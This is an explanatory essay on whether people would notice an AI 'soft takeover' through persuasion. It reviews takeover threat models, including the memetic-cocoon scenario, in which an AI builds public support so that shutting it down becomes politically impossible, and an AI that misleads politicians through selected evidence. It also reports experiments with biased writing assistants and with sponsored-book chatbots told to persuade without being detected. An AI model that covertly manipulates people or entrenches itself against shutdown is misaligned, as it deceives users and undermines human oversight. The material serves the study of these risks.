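# Would people notice a soft takeover by AI persuasion?

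## What is a soft takeover by persuasion, and what would count as detecting it?

A soft takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over society without force, by changing what people believe, value or accept. The idea comes from the literature on catastrophic risk from AI, much of which concerns harder kinds of takeover, in which a system escapes its developers, seizes computers, money or weapons, and overpowers anyone who resists. In a soft takeover, few people resist because AI systems have already shaped what the public wants. Writers who take the possibility seriously often add that the people affected would not notice until it was too late to act. This is a separate claim, because AI systems might change minds on a large scale in full view, and people might also overlook influence that never amounts to control.

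A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes on the forum LessWrong, wrote that plausible stories of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) taking over the world often involve "a soft takeover via persuasion", where the persuasion "really is culture/media domination". AI would produce most media and most knowledge, and would in effect raise children. A superintelligence in that position could take over "without us ever noticing until it's far too late".

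The comment is a few sentences long and contains no argument for the part about noticing. It also leaves unclear what people would fail to notice. They might miss that their opinions had changed, that AI had changed them, or that the changes added up to a loss of control. Evidence against one of these failures may not bear on the others.

### Basic terms

Persuasion is any process by which a person or system changes someone's beliefs or attitudes, fairly or unfairly. A doctor who explains a scan persuades, and so does a swindler. Manipulation is persuasion that works by hiding its aim or method, or by bypassing the person's judgement. The difference matters for detection because someone who was manipulated still has to discover how she was influenced, whereas someone who was convinced by a good argument has already seen what changed her mind.

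Researchers who study persuasion usually measure a belief shift, the difference between a person's view before and after exposure to an influence, and they have to rely on what people report. Barnes warns that some beliefs people profess reflect group membership more than they guide action, and she expects these beliefs to be easier to change and less consequential. A large belief shift in a survey may therefore matter less than its size suggests.

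Drift is a belief shift made of many steps, each too small to stand out. How large it looks depends on the baseline, the earlier view that someone compares the later one with. Suppose a woman rates her support for handing government decisions to AI systems at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and her rating then rises by half a point a week. Each rating is only half a point above the previous week's, but after two years she is 52 points above her first rating and has gone from opponent to supporter.

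A person can sometimes find out what they used to think from a diary or a past survey answer. This is harder for a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence over social institutions, argues that such a loss is difficult to detect partly because observers lack external reference points. If everyone's views change together, nobody nearby still holds the old views for comparison.

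Detection can also fail through false alarms, when people conclude that manipulation took place but it did not. Barnes suspects that false alarms about persuasion have been common. In 2021 she described a great deal of outrage about the influence of Facebook and Twitter on elections "even though the effect is probably small", and she had the impression that people who worried about a decline in public reasoning had mostly been wrong. A society that raised the alarm at every new medium would "notice" a soft takeover, but its alarm would be weak evidence that one was happening.

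### The scenarios and what each assumes about detection

The published scenarios differ in who does the persuading, how strong the persuasion is, and what people could notice.

In the mildest version, humans do the persuading and AI supplies the tools. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined political campaigns, governments and ideological movements using ever better tools to analyse audiences, choose what they read and talk to them through chatbots. He expected the tools to improve slowly and the defences to improve as well, and collective epistemology (a society's shared ability to work out what is true) to get worse overall, though not massively. He did not rule out more extreme outcomes, and he gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

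A modest decline of this kind is hard to detect because it weakens the ability to detect problems. Kokotajlo argued that a society with worse collective epistemology is worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks of AI. He also dated a takeover to the point at which people can no longer prevent it, which may pass long before anything dramatic happens. In the essay, he quotes his earlier remark that control over the future might slip away over several years and that the process may have started already.

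Another commenter under Barnes's post described a similar world, with illustrative numbers. Censorship becomes a hundred times cheaper, and media content that once moved its audience 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum for each weekly hour of exposure now moves it twice as far. The commenter set this in 2026 and stressed that the technology would not look different in kind from what people already used. On that account, people would have nothing new to react to.

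Barnes's own scenarios bring AI systems into closer contact with individuals. In the most demanding one, which she calls "highly competent persuasion", a person is warned that the AI character they are about to meet may lie, show them fake evidence and try to manipulate them. The person then talks to it for as long as they like, and has about an even chance of coming away trusting it more than any other source, at least for the next few days. If that were possible, a warning would not reliably protect people.

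The companion bot in her post needs less power. It is an AI persona tailored to one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is again an even chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and that it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, but someone else can choose the bot's opinions. The user knows about the relationship and may value it, but may not know who chooses those opinions or why.

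Her assistant bot gains influence by being competent. It gives correct answers about daily life, which the user can check, so they come to rely on it for questions they cannot check. In time they let it decide much of what information reaches them, for example by reading its summaries of the news. The usual way of testing a source works against the user here, because the assistant passes every test they can run and they then trust the answers they could not test.

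Barnes put the chance of highly competent persuasion at 15 per cent, and the chances of the companion and the assistant at 30 per cent each, but called these "very made-up numbers". Each is the chance that the technology becomes possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods, if somebody spends roughly $100 million developing it on top of general progress in the field. One reason for doubt was that evolution should have made it hard for untrusted parties to manipulate humans.

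She also guessed that the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of standard alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. That ratio treats persuasion as a problem distinct from alignment, so on its own it understates how often she expected persuasion to play a part. She thought it might be just as reasonable to say that a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would significantly involve persuasion across society.

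Barnes then sketched how the following ten years might go, and people in her sketches notice a good deal. In the optimistic version, people ridicule authoritarian states for their clumsy AI propaganda. In the central version, it is "somewhat obvious" that AI assistants tell people what they want to hear on questions that are hard to check, and nobody makes a real effort to change this. In the pessimistic version, people are so worried about disinformation that they welcome technology for locking in the beliefs they already hold. In the last two versions, being aware of AI influence doesn't protect the public from it. The commenter's claim that a takeover would go unnoticed is stronger than anything in the post.

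Trust earned through competence is also the main idea of a later LessWrong post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026). The post argues that people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman persuading a customer. It assumes AI systems that outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely, and considers politicians who depend on them for advice. They do well to trust the AI because it is usually right, and those who double-check everything fall behind rivals who don't. The danger is an occasional false claim among many true and useful ones. The post suggests that the AI often wouldn't need to lie, since it could choose which evidence to present.

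The post's author thinks that AI systems could bring most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a trusted colleague. He or she does not claim that they could make people believe that 1+1=3, and doubts that they would need that much power over belief to reach their goals. The post also makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: there are no safeguards, training does not reliably give AI systems the aims that people want, and the systems collude instead of exposing one another.

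A commenter objected that the post is about the temptation to defer to a competent adviser, and that "persuasion" is the wrong word for this. The commenter added that human technical advisers are often biased too, and democracies have survived them. The author answered that biased human advisers have had trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advised still did nearly all of the important thinking, whereas an AI system could stand between a politician and most of what the politician reads. Deference does change beliefs, so it counts as persuasion in the broad sense. The point about human advisers is harder to answer. Politicians know that a defence expert tends to dwell on threats from abroad, so they can discount the advice without finding a particular error in it. If they learned to treat AI advice the same way, they would have some protection even against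 false claims they never identified.

The AI system in that post needs to mislead people only occasionally, on particular decisions. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025) describes a longer plan, in which persuasion is the first stage of a takeover. ("Memetic" refers to the way ideas spread and compete, by analogy with genes.) This post assumes an AI system that can shape attitudes on a large scale but cannot yet seize physical infrastructure without an unacceptable risk of being detected and shut down. Persuasion is safer, so the system first builds a broad base of human support, which makes shutting it down politically difficult, and leaves physical power for later.

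The argument assumes that people would notice an open grab for power, so the AI system avoids one and uses persuasion, which they would not notice, or not in time. To support the claim about persuasion, the author mainly asserts that humans are "less attuned to memetic threats" than to overt ones, and observes that individual leaders have risen from obscurity and changed a nation's values. Those leaders are doubtful evidence that people would fail to notice, since political movements are highly visible and their opponents usually see them coming. In this scenario, people could see the movement without knowing what purpose it serves. The author also concedes that the people best placed to shut the system down may not want to, because it is profitable or because they have come to sympathise with it.

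According to the post, the scenario is very uncertain and depends on a long period of middling AI capability and on one system, or nearly one, being far ahead of the rest. The post includes subjective ratings from late 2025, on a scale where 10 most favours the threat. AI's ability to influence people scored 3, and the dominance of a single system scored 2. The highest rating, an 8, was for how hard it already was to shut AI down or severely curtail it.

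An AI system might also pursue such a plan openly, leaving no hidden motive for people to uncover. The essay *partial value takeover without world takeover* considers a system that promotes its own unusual values through writing, video and other cultural means, because some influence over the world's values may serve it better than a small chance of total control. If the change were gradual and left people better off, it is unclear whether it would be bad, and those who noticed it might see no reason to object.

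Kulveit and colleagues describe a takeover that nobody has to plan. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human work and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose some of their explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, and institutions lose a practical reason to keep people satisfied. Each step can be an ordinary decision by a firm or a ministry to use the cheaper or better system. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice, and answer "Not necessarily". Societies may lack "cultural antibodies" against harmful ideas and practices that AI produces, and the harms may be hard to recognise beforehand. The paper cites a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that uses the image of a frog in slowly heating water.

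Much of gradual disempowerment would happen through jobs and budgets, where people could lose power even if their opinions stayed the same. It overlaps with soft takeover in culture, where AI systems come to write, recommend and discuss most of what people take in. An investigator who looked there for a conspiracy would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

### Five levels of detection

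To "notice" a soft takeover could mean any of five things.

1. Noticing the shift: a person realises that their own view has moved from an earlier baseline.
2. Noticing the slant: a person realises that a source favours one side, leaves things out or serves an aim of its own.
3. Attribution: someone establishes that a particular influence caused the change.
4. Public recognition: the finding becomes shared knowledge, so that people and institutions accept it openly and know that others accept it too.
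5. Timely recognition: public recognition arrives while people can still act on it.

Attribution, the most technical of these, means separating a source's effect on someone's view from the effects of everything else, including news, age, friends and reflection. This requires an estimate of how the view would have changed without the source, usually from a control group of comparable people who weren't exposed to it. If support for some policy rises over a year by 12 points among users of an AI assistant and by 9 points among comparable non-users, the assistant accounts for about 3 of the 12. Individual users can't work this out by introspection, because they see only the total change in their view and can't observe how it would have changed without the assistant.

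A story in the post about usually-right advisers shows how a person can reach one level and miss the next. An AI system tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is undermining her, which is false. Over about a month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report with good graphs finds that his foreign-policy advice has been consistently poor, and constituents write in about an issue he had told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the other side of the case, it gives her the weakest counterarguments.

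By the end of the month the politician knows that she used to trust this man and no longer does. She has noticed the shift, and she would probably describe it as having learned something. She has not noticed the slant, because the evidence seems to come from several independent places when all of it traces back to the same AI system. If she then catches the system holding back a strong argument in the adviser's favour, she has noticed the slant as well, but she still cannot tell whether it changed her mind, since she might have stopped trusting him anyway because of his absences. Attributing the shift to the slant would take further investigation, and public recognition that AI systems are misleading officials would take much more than her private suspicion that one system misled her about one adviser.

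People do not always reach the levels in this order. A man may know which way his newspaper leans without knowing how twenty years of reading it have affected him. Researchers with a control group can attribute a change in a population to its cause even when no individual has noticed anything. Public recognition can also come before attribution. If Barnes is right about the size of the effect, this happened in the outrage over Facebook and Twitter, when the public agreed on a cause before anyone had shown that it did much.

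To recognize a takeover in time, people would have to notice it before a deadline that is hard to see while living through it. Barnes thinks there is probably a "point of no return", after which those who control persuasive AI could take over any effort to guarantee truthful AI and use it for their own agenda. Before that point, honest AI systems could protect people who already use and trust them as filters. The same discovery could therefore help much less if it came a few years later. In the memetic cocoon scenario, the deadline passes when so many people would defend the AI system that no government could switch it off.

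Detection would fail in different ways across these scenarios, so the claim that nobody would notice does not apply equally to all of them. Only the comment about culture and media suggests that people would miss the whole process. Users of Barnes's assistant, and politicians with an adviser that is nearly always right, could be well aware that their opinions had changed but miss the slant because the source had earned their trust. In the memetic cocoon scenario, the public would see a movement grow but would not attribute it to an AI system's plan. In the central version of Barnes's forecast, people do notice the slant but lack the will to act on it, so better detection would not solve the problem. Attribution is hardest in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the cause is a process with millions of participants, nearly all of whom could truthfully deny having intended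 the result.

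## Do people notice when an AI shifts their views in one sitting?

A short experiment is the easiest way to test whether people notice. The researchers know the AI system is slanted because they built the slant in. They can compare participants with a control group to measure how far the system shifted their views, then ask them what they noticed. Noticing should also be easier in a single sitting, when participants have only one source to suspect, than over years of exposure to many AI systems.

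### Writing with a biased assistant

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types in an email program or word processor. The experiments had 2,582 participants in all, and the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods beforehand. The work grew out of a 2023 experiment with more than 1,500 people, which Waldron (2023) described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*.

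In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had set up to favour the tests. Pressing tab added a suggestion to the essay. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, so that participants would not guess the survey's purpose.

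People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. Reading a fixed list of its arguments had a weaker effect, so some of the influence came from writing with the assistant. About 30 per cent of the users accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Because these people chose to refuse the suggestions, comparing them with the control group is less reliable, but there is no sign that refusing protected anyone.

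The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used the more advanced GPT-4. The researchers asked people for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the biased assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not.

Most users noticed neither the slant in the AI's autocomplete suggestions nor its effect on them. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most also completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

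The figure of three-quarters may overstate how many people missed the slant, because "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements. In an essay on the death penalty, for example, the assistant continued the words "In my view" with the argument that executions violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A person could find that argument reasonable and still see that it takes one side.

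Users' denials of influence are also hard to interpret, because an average shift doesn't reveal who shifted. If a quarter of users moved by two points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would be half a point, but three-quarters of users would be right to say that the assistant had not influenced them. To show that people are wrong about themselves, researchers need to check whether those who deny any influence moved as far as those who admit it.

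The second experiment also tested whether awareness helps. The researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift. Press accounts differ on how specific the warning was, which matters because a vague notice would have been a weak test. Science News likens it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* calls it a warning about misinformation. But Williams-Ceci and her co-author Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, both say it told people about the bias.

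If so, people can know that a source is slanted and still move towards its position. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly found that labels changed how people saw a chatbot that took their side in personal matters, but not how much it swayed them. However, a warning given before a conversation did help in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

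Williams-Ceci offered three possible reasons why writing with a biased assistant changes attitudes, but the experiments could not distinguish between them. People may adjust the opinion they report to match what they wrote, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they wrote, as a reader would (self-perception). Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily than opposing ones (biased scanning).

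Self-perception and biased scanning would both make the influence hard to notice. Someone who reads an editorial knows that another person wrote it and can treat it with suspicion. But if she writes an essay with autocomplete and then asks herself why she supports standardized tests, she finds the reasons in her own prose, so she feels that she stated an opinion, not that anyone persuaded her. Dissonance would be easier to notice, because Williams-Ceci describes the adjustment as conscious.

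The shift among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions fits biased scanning best. They wrote every word themselves, but they read the assistant's arguments while deciding what to say. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. That would give him a record of his earlier view to compare against, which the people in his experiments did not have in front of them.

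### Shopping with a chatbot that promotes products

A purchase is easier to observe in any one person than a half-point shift in attitude. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest, and a shopper who wasn't steered would pick one about 20 per cent of the time.

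The two experiments, which ran in January and February 2026, compared five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books first, and another was a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade shoppers to take sponsored books: once without telling the shoppers, once with "Sponsored" labels and a warning in advance, and once with an added instruction to be subtle and avoid detection. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, which were about equally persuasive.

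Afterwards the researchers asked whether people had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and asked those who said yes to name the promoted books.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Of the books they named, share that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
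| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Persuading chatbot told to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

These figures avoid the problem with averages in the writing experiments. The instruction to persuade raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent, so it changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 shoppers. Only 22 in 100 reported any steering. Even if all 22 were among those whose choices changed, the other 12 missed it. The number who missed it is probably higher, because some of the people who noticed the steering will have resisted it.

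The people who noticed a bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted, so most failures to detect it came from not suspecting any bias. Salvi and colleagues' statement that fewer than 10 per cent detected the subtle chatbot is based on a combined score, which gives zero to everyone who reported no bias.

About 11 per cent of shoppers reported steering in the two versions where nobody had instructed a chatbot to persuade them. They were not all wrong, since both versions put sponsored books first. But the books they named were sponsored not much more often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so many of them were probably guessing. The subtle chatbot shifted many people's choices, yet only 14.6 per cent of its shoppers reported steering, which is not clearly more than the 11 per cent who reported it without any persuasion.

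The chatbot was less persuasive when it was instructed to be subtle. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open-ended persuasion added 34 percentage points to the share of sponsored choices and subtle persuasion added 14, so the effect was about 60 per cent smaller. An AI system that had to stay unnoticed during a soft takeover might therefore have to rely on much weaker persuasion. A more capable system might lose less by hiding, but this experiment could not test that.

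The chatbots' methods help explain why so few people caught them. They praised sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics that best predicted success were making the other books less appealing, either by adding caveats and warnings or by describing them so flatly that the descriptions gave no reason to read them. A shopper wary of a sales pitch would watch for exaggerated praise and could easily overlook a dull description of a good book. The evidence linking these tactics to success is only correlational, since the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation.

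Adding labels and a warning reduced the share of people who chose sponsored books only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Six in ten of those who used the labelled version said they had perceived no bias or steering, even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some books and the labels were on the screen.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot argued. People may also not call a promotion "bias" when the seller has announced it. In that case, the question did not capture everything they knew, and some shoppers in the other versions may have taken a sales pitch for granted too.

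At the end of the experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. About 38 per cent of those who had used the persuading chatbot kept the book. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept it did so again even after learning this. Perhaps the chatbot had made people want the book, or perhaps they saw little reason to give up a perfectly good one.

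### Rating the size of the influence

A yes-or-no question about bias can't show whether people misjudge how strong an influence was. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments in which people rated that strength, though its main subject is how people and AI systems amplify each other's errors. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, when the right figure was 50. A neural network that learned from their answers said "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

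New participants then judged each group of faces themselves before seeing the network's judgement. They answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time at the start and 61 per cent of the time in the last block of trials. There was no such drift when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

The test of awareness used a simpler task. A cloud of dots moved across a screen for one second, and 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots was moving to the right. After 30 rounds alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, another overstated the percentage by 25 points on average, and the third was about as far off but erred in both directions. Participants again gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

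The biased algorithm still pushed their own estimates up, from 0.6 points too high at the start to 2.7 points too high while they worked with it. The correct algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). On average, they rated the correct algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found no difference in the two algorithms' actual influence. Participants' ratings of the biased algorithm and the one with random errors did not clearly differ, although only the biased one had skewed their estimates.

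The result is weaker evidence of unawareness than it may sound. To compare the two influences, the researchers had to put a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias on a common scale, and a test that finds no difference does not prove that two things are equal. The shift in people's estimates was also small, and someone who typically misses by 15 points could hardly notice a shift of two. Participants did not deny that the biased algorithm had influenced them, but they rated its influence too low relative to the correct algorithm's.

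However, the error may be systematic. People seem to have reported how much they wanted to rely on each algorithm, so their answers would reflect how good they thought it was. If so, people would underestimate the influence of any source they consider poor. Someone who thinks little of a chatbot's political opinions might be wrongly confident that they haven't affected her.

### People who knew that the AI had influenced them

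An experiment on financial advice had a different result. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. The researchers had removed the companies' names and picked stocks that could reasonably be ranked in several ways. Participants then discussed their choice with an AI system and ranked the stocks again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it, whatever the participant preferred.

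For half of the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their values and to facts such as their age. Separately, it adapted its speaking style to the personality of half of the participants. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same throughout. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Adapting the speaking style made no reliable difference to people's rankings.

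The participants noticed that the AI was adapting to them. Those who heard tailored arguments also correctly reported being influenced more. Their sense of being influenced tracked the actual influence, unlike that of the people who watched the moving dots.

The difference may be due to how visible the influence was. These participants committed to a ranking, heard a case for another one, and then changed their answer themselves. A person writing with autocomplete has no such moment to recall. If that is the explanation, people should notice open argument more easily than influence that works through their own writing or through repeated small examples.

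Noticing did not make participants suspicious of the AI. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in seven ratings of it, including how correct, trustworthy and intelligent people thought it was. A sample of 240 could miss small changes, but participants clearly did not turn against the AI. Those whose first rankings differed most from the AI's moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they judged its advice less correct than other participants did.

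The study does not show that most people noticed, either. A higher average rating could come from a minority who felt strongly influenced. Someone could also report being strongly influenced but still think the advice was sincere, without suspecting that the AI would have argued for the same ranking to anyone.

### How far the answers can be trusted

All of these results rely on people's own reports, usually collected once, at the end. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a more sensitive method. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI response, and moved the slider again with their earlier answer still marked on it. After each item, they rated the AI's influence on them from 0 to 100. Participants didn't have to remember their earlier answers, and the researchers could match each influence rating to an actual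 shift. But the mark on the slider may make people more aware of changing their minds than they would be in ordinary life.

Wu and colleagues also asked people which side the AI had taken, and some got it wrong. People appeared to move away from the AI's position in 19.3 per cent of all responses, but this fell to 12.2 per cent when the researchers used the position participants thought the AI had taken. People who misread an openly stated opinion are unlikely to report a subtle slant reliably.

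In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20 per cent of participants were wrong even about whether they had seen an AI summary. One of them later wrote to the researchers that they had been concentrating on other parts of the page. Some people therefore probably fail to report influence simply because they weren't paying attention, and an AI system would not need any skill to exploit that.

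Some people would call any assistant biased, so some reports of bias are false alarms. The book experiment suggests a false alarm rate of about one person in ten. The writing experiments can't be used to estimate this rate because their control group had no assistant to judge. They would have needed a group with a balanced assistant.

People may also know more than they admit, since it is a little embarrassing to say that an autocomplete tool changed your mind about the death penalty. The dot experiment doesn't settle this, because people may readily admit to learning from an accurate algorithm but not to picking up errors from a bad one. The book experiment is more informative because it asked people about the shop rather than about themselves. Saying yes carried little shame, yet fewer than a quarter of the people who met the persuading chatbot without labels did so. Embarrassment is therefore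 unlikely to be the main reason the rest didn't. It could explain more in the writing experiments, and one way to test this would be to reward people for correctly judging how their own views shifted.

It is also unclear whether paid volunteers are less alert than people with something at stake. The book shoppers earned two dollars for about eleven minutes, and a poor choice of novel would have mattered very little to them. Somebody choosing a pension or a medical treatment might look more closely. But the shoppers had agreed to take part in studies that involve deception, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most people shopping online.

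People don't always check an AI's advice, even when the stakes are high. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI. One in five had acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question, and nearly a third of all respondents said the advice had hurt their finances.

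## Why is a slow change in one's own views hard to notice?

Someone whose views drift over months or years usually has no record of what she used to think, unlike the researchers in several of the single-sitting experiments, who had each person's earlier answers. To notice the drift, she has to remember her earlier views and compare her present view with one old enough for the difference to show. People tend to get both steps wrong. Nearly all the evidence about these steps comes from studies without AI, some of them half a century old, so applying it to AI influence is an extrapolation.

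### Remembering what one used to think

People who write an essay against their own opinion, and believe they did so freely, often move towards the position they argued for. Bem and McConnell (1970) asked such people to recall the opinion they had given on the same question a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the essay writers reported their new opinion as their old one.

The order of the questions may explain part of this, because people who have just stated one opinion may feel that their next answer has to agree with it. Later data were consistent with this explanation.

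Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth student, whom the researchers had given persuasive arguments for the other side. Opponents of busing became much less opposed, and most supporters turned against it.

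The students then tried to recall their original answers, knowing that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students in a control group did this well, but those who had been through the discussion recalled views close to their new ones. On average, the former supporters remembered having been opponents, with stronger views than the original opponents remembered having. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position, though some thought it had given them more support for what they already believed.

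These students didn't notice that their own views had shifted, so they had no reason to wonder whether the fourth member of the group had influenced them.

The change in that experiment took one conversation, and the students had to remember back only a week or two. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) found the same bias after people read a one-sided text about spanking children. Those who had changed their minds remembered their earlier belief as closer to their current one than it had been. Markus (1986) examined a much longer interval, using survey interviews with the same Americans in 1973 and 1982. On most issues, the 1973 opinions people recalled in 1982 were closer to their 1982 opinions than to those they had actually given in 1973.

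People seem to reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their present one and adjusting it if they know of a reason it would have changed. A distinct event, such as a religious conversion or a bitter divorce, gives them a reason, but gradual influence, such as two years of reading an assistant's news summaries, rarely does.

The same habit can lead people who expect to have changed to remember a change that did not happen. In Conway and Ross (1984), students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look effective. Someone convinced that chatbots are reshaping everybody's opinions could likewise misremember her own earlier opinions and take the apparent change as evidence.

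### Defending answers one never gave

People who forget an old answer might still reject a false one when they see it. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that somebody has swapped one's choice for another, test this directly. In the first, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People caught only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

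Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a version of the trick on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. While 113 people filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, an experimenter secretly completed a second form and stuck it over their answers. The false form changed about seven answers per person, enough to move their overall score to the coalition they opposed. Asked to explain about four of the changed answers each, people corrected 22 per cent of them. Those who made corrections assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick.

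The final total contradicted what 92 per cent of participants had said at the start, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 points on a 100-point scale towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points in a control group of 47 who saw their real answers. One in ten switched from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other. Hall and colleagues also report that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, but this includes 18 per cent who were undecided at the start.

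Researchers who immediately tell people that their answers were altered cannot see whether the effect lasts, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. They had 140 people at Lund University rate 12 policy statements on a tablet and then go over four of the ratings with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their supposed position, and half also gave reasons for it. Overall, participants accepted 52 per cent of the false ratings, and 232 people in a repeat of the experiment accepted 50 per cent.

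The software chose at random which ratings to falsify, so comparing them with the untouched ones gives a fair estimate of the effect. After a few minutes, people's views had moved about 13 points towards the false rating, and about 5 points of that remained after a week. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 12 and 7. Views shifted more when people had accepted the false rating. A week later, 41 per cent of these views in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the repeat were on the other side of the midpoint, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of untouched views. But people were more likely to accept a false rating if they had been unsure to begin with, so these higher figures overstate the effect on a typical view.

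Giving reasons increased the immediate shift among accepted ratings by about 10 points, which fits the self-perception account of the writing experiments. An AI system that helps people argue for a position might strengthen a shift in the same way, but neither experiment involved AI, and a week is short compared with the years a soft takeover might take.

The untouched ratings hardly changed in a week. Strandberg and colleagues also cite a study in which party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades. Someone who assumes that her politics have not changed will therefore usually be right, but she will be wrong in the unusual case where something has changed them.

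#### Strong views and changes of vote

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the Swedish experiment in Argentina. Trained magicians approached people in Buenos Aires shortly before the decisive round of the 2015 presidential election. The 56 participants detected 40 per cent of the falsified answers they discussed. But none of those who supported a candidate switched, even after seeing a total that favoured the other one. Some said strong feelings kept them from ever voting for the other party.

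An online version, which 3,106 people completed, had a similar result. Participants missed 55 per cent of the falsified answers. Five per cent of participants changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance. This version was a weaker test because people did not see their answers added up and were only told that an algorithm had found them closer to the other candidate.

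In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their attitudes. The feedback made people see themselves as more open to the competing candidate, "at least momentarily". Together, these results suggest that it is fairly easy to get people to accept an altered answer about a tax or a benefit as their own, and that their party loyalty often stays the same when they do.

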